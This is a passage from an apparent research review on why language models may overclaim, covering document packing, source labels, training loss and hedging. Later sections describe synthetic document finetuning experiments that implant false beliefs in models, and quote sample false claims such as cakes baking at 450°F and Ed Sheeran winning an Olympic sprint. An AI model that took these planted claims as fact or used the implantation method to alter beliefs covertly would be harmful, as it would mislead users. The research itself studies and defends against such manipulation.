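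P(separated) = d / L.

| Distance between claim and qualification | L = 2,048 | L = 4,096 | L = 8,192 | L = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens (a hedge in the same clause) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 400 tokens (a caveat some paragraphs away) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 tokens (a limitations section) | 98% | 49% | 24% | 1.5% |

Cutting can therefore separate a claim from a distant caveat, but rarely from a hedge. The last column applies to only a small part of training. Freeburg calculates that four model families from 2024 and 2025, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, each processed over 95 percent of their pretraining tokens in windows of 8,192 tokens or fewer. Two of them used 4,096-token windows for nearly all their pretraining. But many web pages are too short to have a distant caveat. Freeburg cites a web collection in which the median document has 244 tokens.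 A document of that length has about a 3 percent chance of being cut when the window is 8,192 tokens.

The order of a claim and its caveat also matters, because a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. If an article opens by saying that the study was in mice and states its main claim 400 tokens later, a cut between them trains the model to produce the claim without the caveat in context. If the claim comes first, the cut doesn't affect the prediction of the claim, but it removes an example of a claim followed by its caveat.

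Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed Best-fit Packing in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* to avoid most of these cuts. The method splits only documents that are longer than a window. It then takes the pieces and whole documents from longest to shortest and puts each in the fullest window that still has room for it. In their example, which has documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and windows of 8, joining and cutting breaks three documents, while Best-fit Packing breaks only the 14-token one, which is too long for a window. On real data, the method needed less than 0.01 percent more windows than the traditional one, and it could arrange a billion documents in about three hours on a single processor thread.

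To show why cuts might matter, Ding and colleagues analysed an artificial sequence of zeros and ones. The first token, X₀, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token copies X₀ with probability p, which lies between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise takes the opposite value. Model A trains on whole sequences and learns that the first token governs the rest. Its expected loss on each later token is

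−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is the lowest possible. Model B trains on sequences whose first token has been cut off and placed in a window of its own. When model B is later given a whole sequence, it treats the first token as just another noisy copy.

With p = 0.9 and a first token of 1, model A gives a probability of 0.9 that the next token is also 1, while model B gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Model B's loss is higher than model A's even with unlimited training data, but the difference shrinks as more of the sequence becomes visible. The difference shrinks fastest when p is high, because the later tokens then provide almost all the information that the first one did.

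The first token is like an opening statement that a study was done in mice, which affects how a reader should interpret everything after it. But model B is less certain than it should be, the opposite of overclaiming, because its probabilities always lie strictly between 1 − p and p. The example shows that hidden context makes predictions worse, but it explains overclaiming only if we also assume that the text left after a cut sounds more certain than the whole document did.

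Ding and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter language models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of program code. They used both packing methods for each kind of model and compared the results on 22 tasks. The web-text models had context windows of either 2,048 or 8,192 tokens.

The largest improvement in context following was a relative gain of 16.8 percent on MemoTrap, a test in which the instructions conflict with text that a model has memorised. Accuracy rose from 35.6 to 41.6 percent with the shorter window, and from 37.6 to 40.3 percent with the longer one, a relative gain of 7 percent. The formula predicts a smaller gain for the longer window, since a window four times as long has a quarter of the cuts.

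Ding and colleagues also reported that closed-domain hallucination, meaning output that contradicts or goes beyond the material supplied, fell by up to 58.3 percent. That figure comes from the code model, where the share of generated programs that used an undefined name fell from 9.5 to 4.0 percent. Cutting files apart had produced many training examples with this same fault, so the result is good evidence that models learn to omit what cuts remove. The evidence for prose is weaker. With the shorter window, one measure of how faithfully summaries of news articles reflected their sources rose from 32.8 to 39.6 percent. With the longer window, it changed by less than one point, which was not statistically significant. On a second set of articles, packing made no significant difference to faithfulness at either length.

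None of these tests measured hedging or caveats. The results make it plausible that a model trained on uncut documents would pay more attention to an early "in mice", but a summary can pass a faithfulness test and still drop a qualification. The results on science questions may be more relevant. The packed models improved on a harder set (by 2.7 points with the shorter window) but not on an easier one. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn a common fact when some of the documents containing it are cut, but may not learn a rare one. Caveats often appear in fewer documents than the claims they qualify. If a thousand pages say that drug X lowers blood pressure and five mention the 40 adults, cutting one of those five matters far more than cutting one of the others.

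Developers have packed documents in different ways since then. JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Best-fit Packing into windows of 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek-V4's developers also arranged documents to minimise cuts, starting with windows of about 4,000 tokens and extending them in stages to a million. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using the traditional method for the main part of pretraining and Best-fit Packing only for a late stage with long windows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that still joins and cuts documents, in windows of about 16,000 tokens, but moves the cuts in long documents on each pass through the data. A caveat separated from its claim on one pass will usually be next to it on another.

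The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists three options for documents longer than a window: splitting them, dropping them or cutting them into overlapping pieces. Overlap would keep a claim together with a nearby caveat, because any passage shorter than the overlap appears whole in at least one piece.

Joining documents creates the opposite risk, that a claim picks up context from an unrelated document. For example, a page about drug X might follow a paper on mice in the same window. Developers can prevent this with a mask that stops the model from using tokens from other documents. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam use such a mask, but DeepSeek-V3 did not in pretraining. Freeburg notes that Meta found the mask had limited impact at ordinary sequence lengths.

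Developers can thus keep nearly all claims and caveats together if they want to, with almost no downside. But even a long window can't restore a caveat that the web page never contained, and the press releases, news stories and tweets described earlier had often lost their caveats before crawlers collected them.

### Labelling documents with their source

A person can judge a bare claim about drug X by where it appears. A medical journal and an advertisement might contain the same sentence, and a model trained on the text alone has no direct way to tell which one it came from. Several groups have tried adding the source back to the training text.

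In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's website domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They did this for the first 90 percent of training and used plain text for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work without labels. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from marking which documents shared a site, rather than from the names themselves.

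The labels also made it possible to steer the model. It answered 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt included the address of a trivia website, compared with 53.6 percent when it included the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. Adding Wikipedia's address made toxic output less likely. The address of a medical journal might lead the model to make more careful claims, but Gao and colleagues tested only benchmark performance and toxicity. A domain name also doesn't distinguish a newspaper's careful stories about drug X from its careless ones.

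*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) qualifies these results. Web addresses sped up training, so that models trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched models trained without them on 100 billion, but labels for quality or topic did not. Gao and colleagues had found that topic labels worked about as well as addresses, so the evidence on topic labels conflicts. The result for quality labels is more discouraging here, because they are the closest of these labels to a judgement about reliability.

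*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to find out when labels do harm. Models trained with labels became worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short stretch of text. People who ask a chatbot about drug X rarely supply a web address, so a model that depends on labels might be worse at judging from the question how cautious its answer should be.

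Labels can also help readers trace an answer to its source if the model learns to repeat them. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives each pretraining document an identifier, then uses examples to train the model to give the identifier along with its answer. It tests whether the model can do this for documents that none of those examples covered. The identifier could help a reader find the trial of drug X and learn that it had 40 participants, but the answer itself could still omit that limitation.

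The most relevant experiment tested whether a model can learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and on separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did.

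In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. Both strings appeared, and this time all the definitions were correct. When the researchers asked about the new people, the model answered better for those whose definitions carried the string that had been more reliable in the first stage. It had learned new statements to different degrees depending on their source, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this.

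The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the strings no longer predicted which definitions were correct. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a string it had never seen than on those with the trusted string, and this result remains unexplained. The data were also far simpler than web text, where a source may be right about most things but careless about some.

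This matters to the hypothesis mainly because it concerns how a model's beliefs form. A model that had learned to discount a careless health site might be less likely to believe the site's claim about drug X too confidently. The experiment did not test whether the model would also write "may" when stating the claim, since all the answers were short facts.

It also depends on the training data containing better evidence against which to judge a source. In the experiment, the questions and answers provided that evidence. On the web, it has to come from other pages, many of which may repeat the same overstatement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model because so much of the data appears to support them. If twenty outlets have copied the unhedged claim about drug X, the first outlet to drop the "may" will look more reliable than the trial report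 that kept it.

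## What next-token prediction learns from hedged and unhedged claims

The third link in the hypothesis is that next-token training on text with missing qualifications teaches a model to omit them. The mathematics of training partly supports this, but it implies that the model's tendency to omit them depends on context. Imitating human writers could also make a model overconfident even when the training text isn't missing any qualifications.

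### What the training loss rewards

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a high probability adds little to the loss, and one with a probability near zero adds a lot.

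Now take every place in the training set where the same context c occurs, and let p(z | c) be the share of those places where token z comes next. The average loss there is

−Σ_z p(z | c) log q(z | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The first term, the entropy H(p), measures how varied the continuations are and doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, and is zero only when they are identical and positive otherwise. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) derives this split for whole sequences. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that the loss reaches its lower limit exactly when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in every context. A real model can only come close, partly because it always gives some small probability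 to tokens that never occur in a given context.

Suppose 100 passages begin "Drug X", and 10 continue with "may lower blood pressure" and 90 with "lowers blood pressure". If the model has no other context to tell them apart, its loss is lowest when it gives "may" a probability of 10 percent. The average loss on that choice is then 0.33 (using natural logarithms). It rises to 0.47 if the model gives "may" only 1 percent, and to 0.69 if it gives it 50 percent. Training therefore penalises a model for dropping the hedge, and reproduces the imbalance in the text without enlarging it.

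The imbalance can grow when the model generates text. Many systems use a setting called temperature to favour likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "may" 10 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which reduces this to 1.2 percent. A program that always picks the most likely token will never write "may" here.

Context usually does provide clues, however. The table splits the same 100 passages by genre, using invented figures.

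| Kind of text | Hedged | Bare | Best-fitting probability of "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Other web pages | 1 | 87 | 1% |
| No clue to genre | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A model that can tell the genres apart reduces its average loss from 0.33 to 0.12, so training rewards it for picking up clues such as a journal's citation style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) derives a similar reduction in loss in an artificial setting, where a hidden variable determines whether a text gives the correct answer or a random one. The same model could hedge three times in four when continuing a journal article and almost never when continuing a list of health tips. A researcher who tried only one kind of prompt would misjudge what the model had learned.

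There is some evidence that models behave this way with the word "may", which can express either uncertainty or permission. In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) averaged models' internal representations of the word for each sense, then checked which average was closer to each new example. When sentences stood alone, this method correctly classified 99 percent of the uncertain uses for GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but only about a quarter of the permission uses. When an earlier sentence settled the meaning, it correctly classified at least 90 percent of the uses of each sense for both models.

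Language models seem to fall back on the more common meaning of "may", which expresses uncertainty, when context is missing. In a corpus study of mostly written American English, 83 percent of uses had this meaning, although nobody has measured the share in these models' training data. But GPT-2 did badly on this meaning in a small set of remarks from conversations with young children, and much smaller models showed no consistent preference. The model study tested how models interpret "may", so it is only indirect evidence about when they write it.

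*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes closer to testing the frequencies themselves. It fine-tuned four models on two conflicting versions of each fact, and the models gave both versions nearly the same probability, averaging 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL and 0.37 for both versions in Qwen3-4B. Minimizing the loss should produce this result if the two versions are equally common. An uneven split, like the 10 and 90 passages about drug X, would be a more demanding test.

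Even when the majority version is wrong, a model might still learn the correct one from other evidence. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this by training models on contradictory data. An 86-million-parameter model gave correct completions 59 percent of the probability, so it had partly filtered out the errors. But when the false answers all followed one coherent rule, models of every size tested failed to filter them out. Dropping "may" is a similarly regular change, which suggests that it would be hard to detect from the text alone. However, those experiments used false answers, whereas a claim about drug X could still be true without the "may".

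### Why the order of claim and caveat matters

A caveat that follows a claim can't affect the prediction of the claim's tokens, even when both are in the same window. If a web page reads "Drug X lowers blood pressure. The trial enrolled only 40 adults", the model's loss on the first sentence is the same as if the page ended there.

Hedges such as "may" and "probably" usually come before the main verb, so they can affect the model's prediction of it. Limitations sections usually come near the end of a paper. A model trained on complete papers could therefore still learn to state the main result first and its caveats later. Anything that ends the answer early, such as an instruction to reply in one sentence, would then leave out the caveats.

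The late caveat still has some effect on training, because learning to predict "40 adults" changes the model's weights, and the model may use that information in other contexts.

Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with 50 worked examples of answers with epistemic markers and found that the marker's position strongly affected accuracy. When the marker came after the answer, as in "Paris. I think", the model answered 80 percent of 100 trivia questions correctly, close to the 78 percent it scored without markers. When the marker came first, as in "I think it's Paris", accuracy fell to 63 percent. A hedge placed after the answer can no longer influence it, so people who wanted accurate answers from that model had a reason to put the hedge last.

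### Imitating authors who know more than the model

A model could overclaim even if every claim in its training set kept all its qualifications, because people mostly write about things they know. A doctor who has read the drug X trial may report how many people took part, while someone who hasn't read it will usually write nothing about it. The web therefore contains many statements of trial sizes and few admissions of not knowing them. If authors are right in 95 percent of their unhedged statements, their wording is reasonable, but a model that copies their wording and is right only 60 percent of the time is overconfident.

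*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) shows that standard next-token training is equivalent to behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. This method works less well when the expert had information that the records leave out.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out the information that guided the choices. Before the expert chooses, the model correctly gives each box a probability of one half. After the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, which is also correct.

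The trouble starts when the model makes the choice itself. It picks a box at random, because it has no idea where the prize is, and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. It again predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the choice as an intervention. If θ is the prize's location and a is the model's choice, then

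P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ),

where "do" means that the model chose a without knowing θ. Its choice provides no evidence about the prize, so the predicted chance of winning stays at one half.

A forum essay, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, applies the same idea to chatbots. It imagines a Princeton physics professor writing that a certain simulation method is the best in a made-up field. A reader who knows nothing about the field can infer that the method is probably good and that the professor won't take the statement back a page later. The essay argues that pretraining rewards this kind of inference because every training text comes from outside the model and may contain information the model lacks. When the model generates its own text, it makes up any such information. If it guesses the size of the drug X trial, it may then build on the guess as though a cardiologist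 had supplied it.

According to the essay, post-training makes this worse by steering models towards the writing of an ideal expert, who would have no reason to write "I was wrong" or "I am confused". This overlaps with the rival explanation described earlier, in which post-training rewards confident answers. But here the habit comes from pretraining, and post-training strengthens it even if nobody rewards confidence itself.

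The argument also leads to different predictions from the hypothesis about lost caveats. If it is right, restoring every caveat on the web would not fix overconfidence. Overconfidence should be worst for facts that the model has learned poorly, and less of a problem when the prompt contains the relevant information. Ortega and colleagues similarly say that the problem in the boxes example shrinks when the model's observations reveal what the expert knew. If a user pastes in the drug X trial report and the model's paraphrase drops the "may", the author's extra knowledge is a poor explanation for the omission.

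The essay reports no experiments, but other work supports parts of it. As mentioned earlier, Kalai and colleagues proved that models would make errors even after training on error-free text, which means that models will sometimes state guesses. Yona and colleagues cite a finding that models' answers to unfamiliar questions tend towards a default, whose form depends on how the fine-tuning data answered examples that were unfamiliar to the model. If those examples contained unhedged answers, a model would learn to give unhedged answers when it doesn't know.

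One commenter on the essay offers a counterexample from o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. In a published sample of its reasoning, o1 starts to state a fact it has not yet worked out, then goes back and derives it. Training can evidently teach a model to interrupt itself, which experts rarely do in their prose. Another commenter objects that a professor may have an incentive to promote a favoured method. The essay's author accepts this as a flaw in the example but not in the argument. The two explanations could also combine, since a model that treats expert prose as reliable would absorb the experts' exaggerations too.

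*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a small amount of later training can remove this kind of error, because the model has already learned the difficult parts of its task, such as grammar. The examples used in this later training must show what to do given only the information available to the model. To write them for a chatbot, annotators need to know which facts the model has learned. According to the essay, an annotator can look up the size of the drug X trial more easily than find out whether the model knows it.

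### How hedges in a prompt change the answer

If models learn from how people use hedges, a hedge in the prompt should change what the model writes next. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding 50 epistemic markers to trivia questions. For example, they followed "What is the capital of France?" with "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" and let the model finish the sentence. They used four sets of questions and mainly studied GPT-3, which had no post-training as an assistant.

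Accuracy on the same questions could vary by more than 80 percentage points depending on the marker. On a set about national capitals, GPT-3 scored 14 percent after "We realize it's" and 100 percent after many other markers. Across all four sets, it averaged 47 percent after markers of uncertainty and 40 percent after markers of certainty. Factive verbs such as "realize" caused much of this 7-point gap. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, with 82.2 percent accuracy after hedges and 79.3 percent after boosters.

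But hedging did not generally improve answers. On one standard set of questions, GPT-3 scored 63 percent with no marker, and only one of the 50 markers ("Online says it's") did better. The advantage of uncertain markers over certain ones also depended on the setup. In the test with worked examples, when the marker came before the answer, accuracy was 59 percent with uncertain markers and 67 percent with certain ones.

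Zhou and colleagues explain the main result using their search of pretraining data. In posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-answering websites, the markers of certainty they counted appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. Markers of uncertainty appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. By their explanation, "I'm certain it's" leads GPT-3 to write like someone asking for help, who is less likely to have the right answer.

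The half of this explanation that concerns certainty depends almost entirely on the phrase "I know", which appeared 245 times per million words in questions and 69 times in answers. The other markers of certainty are about equally common in both, at roughly 34 and 35 per million words. "I know" often introduces background information, as in "I know how to do this in Python, but", so its frequency is weak evidence of how people present answers. The difference for uncertainty depends less on a single phrase. Even without "I think", hedges are more than twice as common in answers as in questions.

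GPT-3's response to percentages is another sign that models learn how people use expressions as well as what they mean. Its accuracy usually peaked when the prompt expressed 70 to 90 percent confidence, and fell at 100 percent. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from Stack Exchange, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. Such text would do little to teach a model to associate "100%" with correct answers.

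These results suggest that models learn to associate hedges with the situations in which people use them. The results don't show that the corpus patterns caused GPT-3's behaviour, because Zhou and colleagues didn't change the training text. They also supplied the markers in the main experiment, so it can't show how often a model hedges on its own.

More recent work measures confidence as well as accuracy. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave 29 models sets of statements that differed only in the answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran". They converted the probability of each full statement into a confidence score. Most of the models were overconfident. The researchers then added "possibly", "certainly" or a phrase such as "I'm 25% confident that" to the statements.

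Adding "possibly" improved calibration more consistently than numerical expressions of doubt did. Kissling and colleagues suggest that numerical expressions may be rarer in training data, which would fit the frequency account, but they did not count them. Some of the benefit may also not come from the meaning of "possibly", since "certainly" reduced overconfidence too in two instruction-tuned Gemma models, when it should have increased it.

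### From hedges in training text to hedges in answers

If the frequency account is right, models will use hedges about as often as hedges appear in similar contexts in their training text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted epistemic markers in several kinds of public text and in commercial models' answers to questions on academic subjects. Markers that were common in the texts also tended to be common in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. But the researchers could not tell whether the models had trained on those texts. Any two bodies of English would also probably show some correlation, because "may" is more common than "conceivably" almost everywhere.

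In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) traced confidence back to training data more directly. They asked models questions and then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each response, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They estimated each example's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with how training on the model's response would change it.

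A further comparison set every training example about the question's content against every example about confidence. Content examples were more influential 0.78 times as often as confidence examples in OLMo2-13B, 1.42 times as often in OLMo2-7B, and 1.16 times as often in the older OLMo-7B. The largest model's stated confidence therefore seemed to depend more on text about being confident than on text about the subject. This fits the idea that models can learn the language of confidence separately from the knowledge that would justify it. The evidence is weak, though, because the method finds examples by shared words, considers only 20 per response from each stage of training, and estimates their influence without retraining the model.

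Without a pretraining experiment that varies how often the text hedges, the closest tests change later stages of training. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes training on invented facts, each in 15, 6 or 1 wordings. The target answers began "I'm sure the answer is" for facts with 15 wordings, "I think it might be" for those with 6, and "I don't know, my guess is" for those with 1. This setup links hedges to how well the model has learned a fact, but it doesn't vary the share of hedged text. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also fine-tunes models on deliberately hedged answers.

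Training can also change how much a model hedges without anyone intending it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after training on preferences derived from another model's ratings. Across three benchmarks, the number of hedges in its answers rose from 1,874 to 4,263. Forms of "seems to" became about four times as common, while "possibly" rose by only a fifth. LLaVA probably picked up the rating model's stylistic preferences. Pretraining uses far more text and no ratings, so the size of this change is a poor guide to the effect of altering hedges in pretraining text.

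## Whether models absorb warnings attached to training documents

If models overclaim because their training text has lost its qualifications, restoring the qualifications should make them more careful. No pretraining experiment has tested this with hedges and caveats. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train models on documents containing a false claim and an attached warning that the claim is false. Such a warning is far stronger than a qualification like "in 40 adults", but the trained models still mostly treat the claim as true. Careful wording within the claim itself seems to have more effect, although the evidence comes from one small study.

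### How synthetic document finetuning implants a claim

Most of these experiments use synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that present a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model from Meta. They usually trained a separate copy for each claim, in four steps:

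1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.
2. A language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then thought up documents of each type and wrote them. It also criticised and revised its drafts. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
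3. They put the same short tag before every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these measures, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. They trained an adapter on the mixture using the next-token loss. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

The claims came in four grades of plausibility.

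| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Event before the training cutoff | A golfer rejected a move to a rival tour in 2022 | Contradicts some training text |
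| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |

A model can repeat a claim without using it elsewhere, so the researchers measured what they call belief depth. First, they set tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Next, they put the model under pressure by telling it that its recent training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Finally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true.

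The implanted claims passed most of these tests unless they were egregious. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of training on it, the model used the claim but often gave it up under pressure. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted claims, could still distinguish most of the false claims from true ones. It failed on the most plausible claims, including all those about events after the training cutoff.

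Models absorbed the claim better from documents that stated it clearly and directly than from vague ones. This gives the hypothesis some indirect support, since a flat "drug X lowers blood pressure" may teach a model more firmly than a tentative version would. But the revisions that made the documents more direct did not test the effect of hedging separately. The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference.

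That last result seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that their model learned more from a source that had proved reliable. In their experiments, though, the source labels helped the model predict other training text, whereas a famous university's name in the synthetic documents did not.

### Disclaimers placed before documents

Slocum and colleagues added several kinds of warning to the documents to test whether a model would discount those it could recognise as false. They also tried user-assistant conversations in place of documents.

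| Warning | Training text | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence marking the text as synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false" | Documents | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for others |
| The same sentence plus a summary of which parts are false | Documents | Lower for egregious claims, little or no change for others |
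| A notice that this is "a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Documents | No reduction except for egregious claims |
| A short notice of falsehood | Conversations | Lower for egregious claims, no effect on others |
| A summary of the false claims and an instruction to pretend they are true | Documents | None left for egregious claims, partly reduced for others |
| A summary of the false claims and an instruction to pretend they are true | Conversations | None left for any grade |

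When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it detected the disclaimers and identified the documents as false. But it did not learn from the disclaimers in the same way when it was trained on the documents.

The training loss may help explain why. Suppose all 40,000 documents about hot ovens open with the same warning. A model can predict them well by learning either that cakes bake at 450°F or that documents with this warning give 450°F as the temperature. Almost nothing in the training text requires the model to predict the baking temperature when the warning is absent, so both reduce the loss about equally, and training does little to favor the second, more careful version.

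A label should have more influence when it helps the model predict the text that follows. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model simple questions. Before training, it answered as if the fact were its own knowledge 9 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The website addresses described earlier may have worked in a similar way.

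The instruction to pretend worked best, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that training then changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Alternatively, the model may have had less to learn because it could copy the false claims from the summary in its prompt. Copying can't fully explain the result, since documents with a similar summary and instruction still implanted some claims. Either way, the method is a poor guide to what caveats do on the web, because a medical article might warn readers that a trial was small but wouldn't tell them to pretend to believe its result.

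### Fiction notices and edited gradients

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested stronger warnings on Qwen3-8B. Notices before and after each document stated that its contents were untrue. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Penman also trained separate adapters on short texts about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities.

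After training, the model answered questions about the claims with no notice in its prompt. An answer counted as resisting a claim only if it coherently treated the content as false. An answer that made up opening hours for the dentist, for instance, did not count, because it treated the dentist as real. The table shows how often the model's answers resisted the claims.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other entities | Average |
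|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Documents with fiction notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| No notices, gradients edited to mark the content as fictional | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| No notices, gradients edited to mark the content as planted for a safety test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% | 95% |

Models trained with the notices identified the claims as fictional about 9 percent of the time, no better than models trained without them. Their average was lower because of the dentist documents, where the result without notices was very uncertain (30 percent, plus or minus 20 points), so the difference is not good evidence that the notices backfired. Penman's summary gives about 91 percent for edited gradients, which seems to combine the last two rows.

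The last two rows come from a learned module that Penman calls Goggles. During training, the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the optimiser uses it to update the weights. For an input x, an adapter changes a layer's output from W₀x to

W₀x + BAx,

where W₀ is the original weight matrix, which stays fixed, and A and B are small matrices that training adjusts. The module attaches a small network to each adapter. For every token, this network takes in x, the gradient arriving at the layer's output and the adapter's current contribution BAx. It averages its results over the document to get a correction r, and the optimiser then uses g + r in place of the ordinary gradient g. Once training ends, the module is no longer needed, and the adapter works like any other.

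To train the module, Penman needed examples of how a model should talk about fictional content. These came from a teacher, which was Qwen3-8B with extra information in its prompt. The prompt identified the content as fictional and gave the source paragraph and the corresponding real facts. Asked about an invented polymer, the teacher gave its supposed strength but explained that the polymer, its discoverer and the institute were all fictional. A student model, trained through the module on the same documents without any notice, then had to match the teacher's probabilities without the extra information. The module's loss was

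KL(student ‖ teacher) on questions about the claims + KL(student ‖ base) on unrelated questions,

where "base" is the original Qwen3-8B. The second term penalised changes to the model's other answers.

Each round trained an adapter for 20 steps and then adjusted the module according to how well the student matched its targets. The training material covered about 4,000 invented subjects and four larger sets of documents. None of it was about Sheeran, the dentist or the other test subjects, so the module had learned a general way of marking content as fictional. Training the module took about 12 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. Each new model or type of label needs its own module.

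Several controls make it less likely that the module worked by damaging the model or teaching it to deny everything. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed within measurement error. Answers about real facts related to the invented subjects changed hardly more than after ordinary training, though the change was slightly larger with the safety-test label. When Penman trained the module only on short runs of adapter training, resistance to the Sheeran claim fell to 32 percent and the benchmark scores collapsed. The module evidently had to learn how its corrections build up over many steps.

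In a control that is more informative about the hypothesis, Penman trained a model on the documents while also training it to match the teacher's answers directly, without editing any gradients. The model resisted the Sheeran claim 95 percent of the time and the dentist claim 100 percent. Unlike the module, this method needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. But the result shows that a model can learn both what a document claims and that the claim is false, if training rewards answers that include both.

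Neither method shows that a model can learn a document's own caveats. A person decides which documents are fictional, and the method gives them all the same label. A version useful for the drug X trial would have to distinguish "may" from "does" and 40 adults from 4,000. Penman's experiments also cover only adapters on one small model, and the label did not work when the adapter's learning rate was lower than the one used to train the module.

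### Qualifications inside the claim

The type of warning might matter as well as its strength. In a small informal experiment posted on a forum, flat denials did little to stop a model from learning a false claim, but attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's statement that the claim was false, significantly reduced belief. The experimenter had expected these framings to work better because they resemble text that models see in training.

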